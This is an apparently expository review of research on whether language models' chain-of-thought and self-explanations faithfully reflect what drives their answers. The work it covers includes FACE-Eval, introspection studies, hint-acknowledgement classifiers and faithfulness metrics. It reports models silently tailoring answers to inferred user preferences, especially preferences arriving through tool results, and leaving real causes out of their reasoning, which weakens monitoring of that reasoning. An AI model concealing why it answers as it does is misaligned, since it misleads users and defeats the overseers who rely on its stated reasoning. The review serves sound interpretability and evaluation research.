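Models increasingly act as agents that search files and call other software, so a cue may come from a retrieved email instead of the user's question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, built FACE-Eval, a set of 5,100 prompts, to compare the two routes. In one scenario, the model answers a question about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the prompt includes text that indicates whether the user leans liberal or conservative. This text is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as messages or browsing history, from which the model has to infer them. The same text appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

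The researchers counted an acknowledgement only if the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer, since a model can mention a preference without revealing that it will act on it. They then calculated

unstated adoption = share of answers that match the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

For example, if half the answers match the preference and the decision is stated in the reasoning for 60 percent of those matching answers, unstated adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent of all answers.

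All 15 open-weight models stated the decision less often when the cue came through a tool result rather than a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material rather than read it in a summary. They adopted the preference without saying so 3 to 21 percentage points more often with tool results than with user messages. Failure to understand the cues does not explain these differences. The eleven models that took a separate reading test identified the preferred side more than 80 percent of the time, and models still stated the decision more often with summaries than with raw material when they had rated both as about equally clear.

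Chance may explain some of it. Each question had two sides, so an answer could match the user's preference by accident. Gema and colleagues kept only cases where the same model had given an uncommitted answer without the cue. This rules out firm prior positions, but the model could still have picked a side arbitrarily. Overall, between 43 and 58 percent of answers matched, with the lowest figure for raw material from tools. If a larger share of the matches in that group were accidental, the reasoning there would look less open than it was.

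Neither of two simple remedies reliably closed the gap in unstated adoption between tools and user messages. One was telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning. The other was instructing them to say where each relevant piece of information came from and how it shaped the answer. That instruction narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. For the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mainly because unstated adoption rose for user messages.

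The researchers also gave transcripts from eight of the models to GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, and asked how far each answer had been tailored to a preference. It separated the answers that followed a preference from the rest with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.73. Nearly all of this performance came from the context and the answer. The written reasoning contributed at most 0.02 of the AUC, and no detectable amount when the cue came from a tool.

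### Is an omission unfaithful?

A rationale can leave out a cause without saying anything false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that researchers have mistaken incompleteness for unfaithfulness. A model's computation is spread over many components, so a short linear text has to compress it and leave parts out. The researchers tested three small models with three hints: a professor's opinion, an answer in markup, and black squares marking the answers. At least 80 percent of the chains of thought left out the hint that had changed the answer, much as earlier studies had found. The researchers then gave three reasons not to dismiss these chains of thought.

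Many of these chains influenced the answer. In many settings, replacing the whole chain with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases, and the rate reached 60 percent. In another test, the researchers trained the model to forget a single written step and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

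They also sampled many chains for the same question. If *n* samples follow the hint and *c* of them mention it, the probability that a random selection of *k* includes at least one mention is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Suppose 20 samples follow the hint and 2 mention it. A selection of 5 then has a 45 percent chance of including a mention, although only 10 percent of the samples contain one. For the professor's opinion, Google's Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 90 percent with 16 samples, while the other two models stayed below 50. The researchers infer that the model often had the hint available to report but left it out of a particular chain. For the markup and the black squares, extra samples made little difference.

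This evidence is weaker than it looks. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13 percent of its attempts at every question would also reach about 90 percent with 16 samples. The researchers take the flat results for the other hints as a sign that mentions do not occur at random, but a mention rate near zero would also produce flat results. A user normally sees only one rationale, so the rate for a single attempt is the one that matters.

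Their third argument separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let *x* be the question and *c* the chain written for it, and let *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ be the question with the hint and the chain written for that. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

The direct effect is measured by showing the model the hint but keeping the reasoning it wrote before seeing it. The indirect effect is measured by hiding the hint and supplying only the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it. For the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though that reasoning did not mention the professor. The direct effect was generally larger for the markup, which gives the answer outright, while the indirect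 effect was generally larger for the black squares.

These results count against the view that the written reasoning has no effect on the answer, but they don't show that it explains why the model answered as it did. If a professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided argument, and the argument then produces the answer, the indirect effect will be large, but a reader still won't learn why the argument was one-sided. On Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees, such a rationale is partly faithful, and how faithful it is depends on how much of the answer the missing cause explains.

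The objection does show that people misread the acknowledgement rates. A rate of 25 percent means that the reasoning omitted a known cause in three quarters of the cases. It does not measure whether the stated reasons were genuine.

### Rules instilled by training

A model could cite a cue in the prompt by guessing that it would influence a reader. Training can instead plant a reason that does not appear in the prompt.

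*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024), an early study, introduced ArticulateRules, a collection of tasks in which a model labels strings of five words as true or false. Each rule fits in a sentence, and a typical one is that the string contains the word "lizard". The model sees labelled examples, labels new strings, and then states the rule in its own words. The researchers altered some strings, for instance by replacing "cat" with the Spanish "gato", to exclude rules that merely resembled the intended one.

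On the three rules that each model had learned best, GPT-4 stated the rule correctly 72 percent of the time and the older GPT-3 only 7 percent. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3, training it further on a narrow set of examples, until it followed ten rules with more than 90 percent accuracy, even on altered strings. When asked to state the rule, it was wrong all 200 times. After more training on correct explanations, it still never stated seven of the ten rules correctly, and it was right more than 15 percent of the time on only one. It did better when choosing between two possible explanations, beating chance on nine rules.

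A model can therefore follow a rule almost perfectly without being able to state it. GPT-4's success is harder to interpret because the labelled examples were still in the prompt when it stated the rule. It could have worked the rule out from them, as any reader might.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, removed the examples from view and made the rules impossible to guess. They invented 100 decision-makers, each of whom faced one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each decision-maker had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The decision-maker chose the option with the higher score:

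score = Σ *wᵢ* × *aᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of an attribute and *aᵢ* is its value, rescaled to a common range. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 60 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and the other attributes are equal. A condo with rescaled values of 0.8 and 0.9 scores 48 − 36, or 12. Another with values of 0.5 and 0.2 scores 30 − 8, or 22, so Macbeth chooses the smaller condo with lower ceilings.

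The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data.
2. Each model made 50 new choices for each decision-maker. From these, the researchers estimated the weights that it was actually using, which correlated with the intended ones at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o mini.
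3. In separate conversations, they told the model to consider a choice but report only how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They averaged ten such reports.
4. They compared the reported weights with the weights in use.

As a control, they put the same questions to the original models, which had not learned the preferences. They then fine-tuned the models again, this time on accurate reports for half the decision-makers, and tested them on the other half. The table shows how well each set of reports correlated with the weights that the models used after learning the preferences:

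| Who gave the reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | .10 | −.01 |
| Model trained on choices | .54 | .50 |
| Model also trained on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |

The first row rules out common sense as an explanation, since a model with the same background knowledge but no training on the choices could hardly predict the weights. The models also could not have observed their own choices, because they made those choices in other conversations. Still, a correlation of .54 means the reports accounted for only about 29 percent of the variation in the weights. Training on reports raised this to about 55 percent. The best comparable result for people is a correlation of about .80.

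Training on reports also helped with preferences that had not been planted. For 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, the models relied on their own ideas of what the character would want. The training raised the correlation from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o mini. But these preferences did not come from random weights, so a model could choose sensibly for Valjean and also describe what a sensible Valjean would care about, without either answer depending on the other.

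### Self-knowledge or stored description?

Plunkett and colleagues say they do not know whether their models introspect. The models may have learned to describe Macbeth correctly while learning to choose like him, in which case they could report on a choice without using any information about the choice itself.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. A model's report must depend on internal states that can't be inferred from the input alone. It must also come from a representation *about* those states, since every output depends on the model's internal states in some way. They credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls against guessing from the input, but note that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge rather than real-time monitoring of internal states.

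Other well-known results did worse. In one earlier study, models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the words of the input, before the model had processed them in context, and these classifiers predicted the labels as well as the models did. When the labels came from a probe trained on random categories, which could not be inferred from the meaning of the text, Llama 3.1 8B did little better than always giving the most common label.

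They also re-examined an experiment in which Anthropic's models sometimes detected that a researcher had added a concept to their activations. In a new condition, they left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often reported this, too, as tampering with their internal states. Even when the models were given a separate option for reporting interference through the prompt, they could not reliably tell the two apart. The models' reports may have reflected only that something was unusual.

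A rationale can be faithful without meeting the second condition. If a model has an accurate stored description of how it weights ceiling height, its report matches the real basis of its choices. But when a particular verdict departs from the model's usual pattern, a stored description would still give the usual reason, and the rationale for that verdict would be wrong.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for evidence inside the model. They call a report grounded if it arises from the process that it describes, as opposed to merely agreeing with it. They repeated the experiment with open models from the Qwen3 family, training them only on choices. All sizes learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its weights accurately. That ability came late:

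| Stage of training (32 billion parameters) | Choices match the planted weights | Reports match the choices |
|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 steps | .82 | .25 |
| After 3,000 steps | .92 | .83 |

To find out what had changed, the researchers removed the effects of training from successive layers. In the later version, the information about preferences had moved five or six layers closer to the input. They suggest that the parts of the network that put information into words can use it only if it arrives early enough. A second experiment supports this idea. The 14-billion-parameter model gave much better reports when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

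Next they tested whether choices and reports used the same components. Starting from the early and late versions, they trained 32 matched pairs of models, each on one new character. For every component added in that training, they estimated its contribution to the choices, *u*, and its contribution to the reports, *v*. They then calculated

similarity = (*u*·*v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

This measure is 1 when the same components matter in the same proportions for both tasks and 0 when the two patterns are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. When the researchers switched on only the components that mattered most for one task, the accurate reporters also recovered the other task with 8 to 12 times fewer components.

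The result suggests that accurate reports can share a cause with the choices they describe. The test doesn't require interpreting the report's content, but it distinguishes groups of models better than individual models because the scores overlapped. Atkinson and colleagues note that an accurate model with a low score might be describing its preferences correctly through a separate mechanism. The comparison is also confounded because every accurate reporter came from the late version and every inaccurate one from the early version, so the similarity could reflect some other difference between the two versions.

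### Recovering the reason from many choices

Training a model to have a preference changes the model. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, instead used unmodified models and inferred the main reason for each choice from many other choices. The models compared two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, rated low, medium or high, and was better than the other on at least one. The model chose an option and said which attribute had mattered most.

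For each model and subject, the researchers fitted a formula to the choices on 400 problems:

P(choose A) = σ(*b* + Σ *βᵢ dᵢ*)

Here *dᵢ* is the number of levels by which A beats B on an attribute, *βᵢ* is the weight of that attribute, and σ converts the total into a probability. The attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice is its *driver*. Suppose drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy (weight 1.5), two levels better on durability (weight 0.4) and one level worse on safety (weight 1.2). The contributions are 1.5, 0.8 and −1.2. If *b* is zero, the total is 1.1, so the probability of choosing A is 75 percent and the driver is efficacy.

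On 100 new problems for each subject, the formula predicted the models' choices 80.4 percent of the time. The attribute the model named matched the driver 61.0 percent of the time. The eight versions tested were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 14B and Ministral 3 14B, each with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning raised the match rate for the two GPT-5 models and Qwen3 in every subject, but lowered it for Ministral, whose two versions were separately trained models.

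The 61 percent figure partly reflects errors by the formula. The researchers defined the driver by the choice the formula predicted, which was wrong in about a fifth of cases. In those cases, a model that names an attribute favouring the option it actually chose cannot match the driver, which favours the other option. If the models always named such an attribute, all the matches came from the 80.4 percent of cases the formula got right, and the match rate there was about 76 percent. However, a model could score well above 25 percent just by naming any attribute on which its choice was better. When two of the four attributes favour the choice, picking one of them at random matches the driver half the time.

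Disagreements were also more common when two attributes contributed almost equally, so many of the errors, though not all, are near misses. When Freedman and Toni used the option the model had actually chosen, they found mismatches in 42 percent of the closest cases and 11 percent of those where one attribute clearly dominated.

The researchers checked the formula by removing attributes from the descriptions. In 314 cases where the driver identified by the formula differed from the attribute the model named, removing the driver changed the choice 59 percent of the time, and removing the named attribute changed it 36 percent of the time. The formula had usually identified the more influential attribute, but the model's stated reason was often a real influence too. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, the models named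 that attribute in fewer than 1 percent of cases.

### What carries over to source attribution

The cue experiments apply most directly, because a tester can plant a false source beside a text. One reader of Kelsey Piper's article did this by accident when a list of favourite writers in the account settings steered Claude's guesses. A tester could do it deliberately by labelling a passage's file with the wrong author's name or having a tool return that name with the passage. If the verdict follows the false name but the rationale mentions only rhythm and word choice, the rationale has omitted a known cause. The FACE-Eval results suggest that this omission would be more common when a tool supplies the name.

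Such a test would detect reliance on information around the text but would provide little evidence about reasons drawn from the text itself. The findings on complex hints offer limited reassurance about those reasons, since models mention a complex hint partly because they have to write out the working. GPT-5.5 could recognise machine-written texts before writing any explanation, so that task would not require it to state the real basis for its judgement.

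Explaining the trained preferences was also easier than explaining an attribution in that Plunkett and colleagues gave their models the names of the five attributes, so the models only had to supply numbers. A model explaining why a passage sounds like a certain columnist has to find the features as well as weigh them. GPT-3's failure to state rules about single words shows how hard it can be to find features, although much stronger models have appeared since.

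A tester could narrow the gap by planting preferences about style. Invented editors could choose between passages using random weights on measurable features, such as sentence length, commas, contractions and repeated openings. The tester would train the model on these choices, then ask it to report the weights, first with a list of the features and then without one. A large drop in accuracy without the list would mean that the model's self-knowledge depends on someone else naming the features. Even a good result would apply only to a skill learned this way. Atkinson and colleagues found that accurate reporting depended on where in the network the training had stored the preferences, and nobody knows where a chatbot stores what it learned about authors from ordinary text.

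A planted reason need not have a description. A tester could train a language model to tell apart texts written by the two randomly steered copies in Ardoin and colleagues' study, and then ask for its reasons. There is probably no stylistic rule to report, so how often the model confidently cited transitions or tone, instead of admitting that it could not explain, would indicate how readily it makes up reasons.

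## How far the methods agree and how reliable each is

Perturbation, counterfactual and probing tests go wrong for different reasons, so a tester who runs all three on the same rationale can rule out possibilities that no single test can.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a model reads 400 passages, 200 from each of two sources, A and B, and names the right source 82 percent of the time. It makes 36 mistakes on each source, so it answers "A" 200 times and "B" 200 times. When it answers "A", it mostly cites the passage's frequent dashes. The tester gets four results:

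1. Removing the dashes lowers accuracy by 3 points. Removing the same number of other punctuation marks also lowers it by 3 points.
2. Adding dashes to the 200 passages that the model attributed to B changes 8 verdicts. Asking again about the unedited passages changes 6.
3. A probe accurately predicts a passage's rate of dashes from the model's activations.
4. Steering along the probe's direction changes no verdicts.

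The removal result suggests that the dashes were not necessary for the verdicts. Alone, it does not show that the dashes had no influence, because another feature that favours "A", such as short clauses, may have been enough to produce the same verdicts without them.

Adding dashes tests that possibility. If it were true, a passage with neither feature should switch to "A" when dashes are added, but barely more verdicts changed than when the unedited passages were run again. This result alone doesn't rule out that the model answers "A" only when a passage has both dashes and short clauses, because adding dashes to a passage without short clauses would then have no effect. But if the model needed both, removing dashes from A's passages would have changed many verdicts, and it did not. Together, the two edits count against both patterns.

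These results do not exclude a small effect. The difference between 8 and 6 changes in 200 is one percentage point, with a 95 percent interval from about −3 to 5 points. Dashes could also be one of many weak cues that the model adds up, shifting the probability of "A" but seldom changing the verdict. The tester would have to compare probabilities to find out.

The probe rules out the explanation that the model does not register dashes at all. The steering result suggests that this information has little effect on the verdict. This result would be more convincing if the same steering changed something else, such as the model's answer when asked how many dashes a passage contains. Otherwise the tester may have steered too weakly or along the wrong direction.

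The results suggest that the rationale describes the passages correctly and that the model has the information it reports, but that dashes are at most a minor cause of its verdicts. The rationale is therefore unfaithful as an account of the main reason for those verdicts. None of the tests identifies what the model used to reach 82 percent.

Now suppose that adding dashes changes 60 of the 200 verdicts, adding the same number of semicolons changes 7, and the other results stay the same. Dashes can then produce the answer "A", so the removal result probably means that another feature in A's own passages is enough to produce that answer without them. The rationale is partly faithful, because it cites a real cause but omits another. The steering result now probably means that the probe found a direction that represents dashes but is not the one that affects the verdict.

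### Explanations known to be faithful or unfaithful

When tests disagree about a real rationale, nobody knows which of them is right. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, addressed this by making pairs of explanations, one faithful and one unfaithful, with a method they call causal diagnosticity. They edit a model's knowledge to create two versions that give the same answer for different reasons. An explanation that is faithful for one version is then unfaithful for the other. They did this for four tasks:

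- In fact-checking, the question might be whether Rihanna is a singer. One version has the planted fact that she is a researcher, and the other that she is a lawyer. Both answer "no".
- In analogies, the model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to". One version still has Paris as the capital of France. The other has Lyon, so it can rely only on Paris being a French city.
- In counting, the model says how many of "apple, dog, grape" are fruit. One version counts the apple and the grape. The other has the apple as an animal and the dog as a fruit, so it also answers "two".
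- In multi-step reasoning, the model says whether Baldwin has more children than Eastwood. Eastwood has seven in both versions, while Baldwin has three in one and four in the other.

A good test of faithfulness should give the faithful explanation the higher score:

diagnosticity = share of pairs where the faithful explanation scores higher + ½ × share of ties

Random scores would give 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava examined simulatability and the four ways of altering a chain of thought that Lanham and colleagues had used. They also examined CC-SHAP, which compares how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation. In each cell below, the first number is for Qwen2.5 7B and the second for Gemma 2 9B:

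| Test | Fact-checking | Counting | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the explanation with dots | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.63, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.59 |
| Cut the explanation short | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.44 |
| Insert a mistake | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.40 |
| Reword the explanation | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.43, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation before the answer | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.44, 0.49 |
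| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.55, 0.47 | 0.44, 0.66 |
| Simulatability | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.51 |

The table omits analogies because the edits were unreliable on that task. If an edit works, the edited model should assign a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. That was true of nearly all the fact-checking pairs but fewer than half of the analogies, probably because the models had learned the real capitals too well.

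The only test that beat chance on every task with both models replaced the explanation with dots and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. When the researchers recorded only whether the answer changed, the test's score on fact-checking with Qwen dropped from 0.83 to 0.50. Most of the other tests also did better with a graded measure than with a yes-or-no one.

Scoring choices also affected the overall conclusion. In their first draft, Zaman and Srivastava counted ties as failures and concluded that all the tests often failed to beat chance. Simulatability, which nearly always produced a tie, scored 0.01 for Qwen on fact-checking in the draft and 0.50 in the published version. The dots test's score for Gemma rose from 0.28 to 0.89. Ties cannot explain much of that rise, because the dots test gives continuous scores, which seldom tie. In the published version, Zaman and Srivastava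 note that results depend heavily on whether a test counts only falls in probability or changes in either direction. This choice may explain the rise.

The dots test may not do as well on rationales about source. Every unfaithful explanation in these pairs conflicts with a fact that the researchers planted, usually by adding a sentence to the prompt, so a test can do well by detecting the conflict. A rationale that cites dashes in a passage full of dashes has no such conflict to detect, even if the dashes had no effect. The method also cannot evaluate the insertion test of Atanasova and colleagues, because that test requires the model to write a new explanation after each edit.

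### Labels from experts

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead used human labels as the standard. They collected chains of thought from two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and two commercial ones, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions covered logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful, discussed the cases where they disagreed, and discarded those they could not settle. They labelled 389 of 1,183 chains unfaithful.

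The researchers compared eleven detection methods with these labels, including random guessing. The table averages the methods' F1 scores over the four sets of questions:

| Method | Open models | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judges the whole chain | 72 | 52 |
| Language model judges each step | 64 | 45 |
| Insert a mistake | 52 | 38 |
| Trace the answer's probability through the chain | 47 | – |
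| Cut the chain short | 45 | 37 |
| Reword the chain | 39 | 40 |
| Shuffle the answer options | 38 | 30 |
| Measure the information each step adds | 38 | – |
| Remove steps | 37 | 35 |
| Measure how predictable the text is | 37 | – |
| Guess at random | 40 | 25 |

(The dashes mark methods that need the model's internal probabilities.)

The language-model judges did best, and several other methods did no better than guessing on the open models. Even the higher scores are less impressive than they look, because about a third of the chains are labeled "unfaithful", and applying that label to every chain would give an F1 score of about 49 over the whole collection.

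These results depend on the accuracy of the labels, and it is doubtful that experts can judge faithfulness by reading. The annotators saw the question, the chain and the answer, but had no evidence of what caused the answer. Their instructions were to look for gaps, contradictions and signs of after-the-fact justification. In one example, a model was asked what "coma" originally stood for. It traced the word to the Greek for deep sleep and concluded, reasonably enough, that "coma" was not an abbreviation. The annotators labelled the chain unfaithful for overturning earlier reasoning without explanation. They labelled another chain unfaithful because it "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning".

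The annotators agreed closely, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.81 to 0.97 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But this was after they had discussed their differences, so it does not measure how often two people would independently choose the same label. The language-model judge's prompt also uses much the same definitions as the annotators' guidelines, so the judge's success may reflect shared criteria more than an ability to detect what caused an answer.

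The labels also depend on whether the answer was right. Annotators labelled as unfaithful 52 percent of the chains with wrong answers, but only 23 percent of those with correct answers. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) audited the benchmark in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* and found that whether the answer was wrong predicted the labels with an AUC of 0.696, better than every signal designed to detect unfaithfulness. They report that 69 percent of the unfaithful labels were on wrong answers, while the benchmark's own counts give 52 percent, so they may have analysed a different part of the data. Models may explain themselves less faithfully when they lack the relevant knowledge, but a wrong answer can also make annotators more suspicious of the reasoning, and the labels do not distinguish between these explanations.

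The labels are more useful for measuring whether a chain of thought is coherent. Coherence is part of what Barez and colleagues mean by faithfulness, but measuring it would not help a tester decide whether dashes influenced a verdict.

### Three readings of the same reasoning

Planting a cue avoids the need to guess what caused an answer, but someone still has to judge whether the rationale acknowledges the cue. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the 10,276 reasoning traces from his earlier study of hints, all from cases where a model had switched to the hinted answer.

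- A search for 38 text patterns, such as references to what the professor suggested, counted 74.4 percent of the traces as acknowledging the hint.
- The same search, followed by a vote of three language models on traces without a match, counted 82.6 percent.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, counted 69.7 percent.

The figures for the pattern search are inconsistent. Young's breakdown by type of hint implies an overall rate of about 82 percent for it, not 74. The other two classifiers' figures do add up, and they differed most on hints that involve social pressure:

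| Hint | Search and vote | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes it | 97% | 54% | 0.06 |
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 69% | 36% | 0.11 |
| Markup lists it as the key | 60% | 70% | 0.36 |
| Someone obtained it without authorisation | 88% | 79% | 0.35 |
| The automatic grader expects it | 81% | 78% | 0.42 |

In 883 cases only the search and vote found an acknowledgement of the professor's answer, and in 2 cases only Sonnet did. Typically, the model mentioned the professor's answer but said it had analysed the problem itself and reached the same conclusion. The pattern search counts any mention as an acknowledgement, while Sonnet rejected these cases because the reasoning presented the agreement with the professor as a coincidence.

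The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve under the search and vote, with 98.9 percent, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3 percent. OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. The rankings had a correlation of 0.67, but with only twelve models the 95 percent interval was wide, from 0.16 to 0.90.

Young argues that both readings are defensible and recommends reporting a range, but the stricter reading seems better for testing faithfulness. The model had changed its answer to the professor's, so the hint was probably a cause in most cases. A rationale that mentions the hint but presents the answer as an independent conclusion misdescribes the hint's role. The looser reading suits someone who only wants a warning that a hint was present. Young had no human labels to show how well Sonnet applied the stricter standard. Sonnet was lenient in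 some cases, such as when it counted a vague reference to the "expected format" as an acknowledgement of the markup.

The same ambiguity would arise in source attribution, where a rationale might mention a passage's dashes but give its rhythm as the reason for the verdict. A tester should therefore record separately whether a rationale mentions a feature and whether it gives that feature as a reason.

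### Do the tests only measure consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that most of these tests do not measure faithfulness. The tests change an input or an explanation and compare the outputs, without examining how the model produced them. A model could generate answers and explanations by separate internal processes that happen to produce consistent text, so consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

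Eight tests, run on eleven open models and five tasks, disagreed widely. When Llama 2 7B judged premises and hypotheses, the share of its explanations that passed ranged from 1 percent on a test with a planted suggestion to 65 percent on a word-insertion test. GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, hardly reacted to any edit. It therefore scored 100 percent on two tests that treat a changed answer as a sign of unfaithfulness and zero on three that treat an unchanged answer as one.

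The GPT-2 result is a strong reason not to treat any single pass rate as a measure of faithfulness. Disagreement between tests is a weaker reason, because they can measure different things and all be correct. In the second version of the invented example, removing dashes had no special effect but adding them changed many verdicts, and both results were informative.

The objection is also more persuasive for some claims than for others. If a rationale cites a feature of the input, such as dashes, a tester can change that feature and compare the verdicts. This gives direct evidence of whether the feature is a cause, without looking inside the model. But if a rationale describes a method of computation, outputs may never expose an error. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carries the one when adding is consistent with every sum it gets right.

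Other researchers have responded by measuring what happens inside the model. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations to see which affect its output. It then checks whether the same internal causes support the answer and the explanation. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, erase the information in a written step from the model's parameters and measure the effect on its answer. Both methods provide evidence unavailable from comparing outputs. However, patching still measures a kind of consistency, and Parcalabescu and Frank point out that nobody knows how much two internal processes may differ before an explanation stops being faithful.

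A test that comes closer to the model's workings is not necessarily more accurate. Parcalabescu and Frank designed CC-SHAP to do this, though they accept that it too measures consistency. In Zaman and Srivastava's comparison, CC-SHAP usually scored near chance and did worse overall than a test that replaces the explanation with dots. The comparison has weaknesses, but it does not support CC-SHAP as a better measure.

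### Are self-explanations a special case?

Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and argue that existing tests do not suit the explanations that language models give of their own answers. They give three reasons:

- Language models can give different answers and explanations when they receive the same input twice, so a single run proves little.
- Language models are sensitive to trivial changes. Removing a comma can alter the answer, so an edited input may not be similar to the original in the way the test assumes.
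- Removing or replacing words is unreliable. A model may answer from stored knowledge, refuse to answer, or respond to a hidden pattern in the edited text.

Better experiments can deal with much of this. The invented example includes a plain repeat, which measures how often verdicts change when the input stays the same, and a comparison with other punctuation, which measures sensitivity to small edits. A tester can count refusals separately. The test is meant to detect mismatches such as a model answering from stored knowledge while its rationale cites the passage.

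Herrewijnen and colleagues partly concede this. They write that an explanation is unfaithful if it attributes a prediction to certain features but masking those features leaves the prediction unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the tests are unsuitable. The criterion is also too strict, because the model may have used another feature in place of the masked one.

The tests are limited when a model's answers vary between runs. Suppose a model answers "A" in 70 of 100 runs on the same passage and cites dashes each time. Editing the dashes can show whether they affect how often it answers "A", but not why one run produced "A" and another "B", since the difference may come from random sampling. The tests are therefore better at assessing a model's rationales over many runs and passages than at certifying a single one.

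Herrewijnen and colleagues propose paying more attention to whether explanations help people make good decisions. But they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still requires testing faithfulness.

### Comparing the methods

The table compares the main methods, assuming that the tester has used suitable controls:

| Method | Access needed | What a positive result shows | What a null result shows | Main source of error | Cost |
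|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or mask the feature | Verdicts, ideally with probabilities | The verdict partly depended on the feature | The verdict did not need the feature, but another may have covered for it | Damage to the text | Low |
| Change the feature to another value | Verdicts, ideally with probabilities | The feature can change the verdict | The feature had little effect in these passages | Side effects of the edit | Moderate, because people must check the edits |
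| Predict other verdicts from the rationale | Verdicts and rationales | The rationale contains useful information about the model's behaviour | The rationale is too vague or inaccurate to help | Any sensible explanation may help | Moderate |
| Probe the activations | Activations | The information is present | This probe could not find the information | Features that vary together | High: open model and labelled passages |
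| Steer the activations | Ability to change activations | The direction can affect the verdict | The direction has little effect, or the steering failed | Unnatural activations | High |
| Plant a reason | The prompt, or the ability to train the model | The rationale can report this cause | The rationale omitted a known cause | Accidental matches and disputed acknowledgements | Low for a cue, high for training |

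Tests of the same kind can require very different amounts of computing. For each example, Parcalabescu and Frank needed two runs of the model for a test with a planted suggestion, about three minutes for one that rewords the reasoning, and about four minutes for CC-SHAP. Running all their tests on 100 examples took between 6 and 36 hours for each model and task. Judging the answers can be cheap by comparison. Young paid $48.99 for Claude Sonnet 4 to classify all 10,276 traces.

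The number of passages needed depends mostly on the size of the effect. In the first version of the invented example, adding dashes changed 4 percent of verdicts, and a repeat without them changed 3 percent. If those were the true rates, a tester would need about 5,300 passages in each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If adding dashes changed 30 percent of verdicts, as in the second version, about 30 would be enough.
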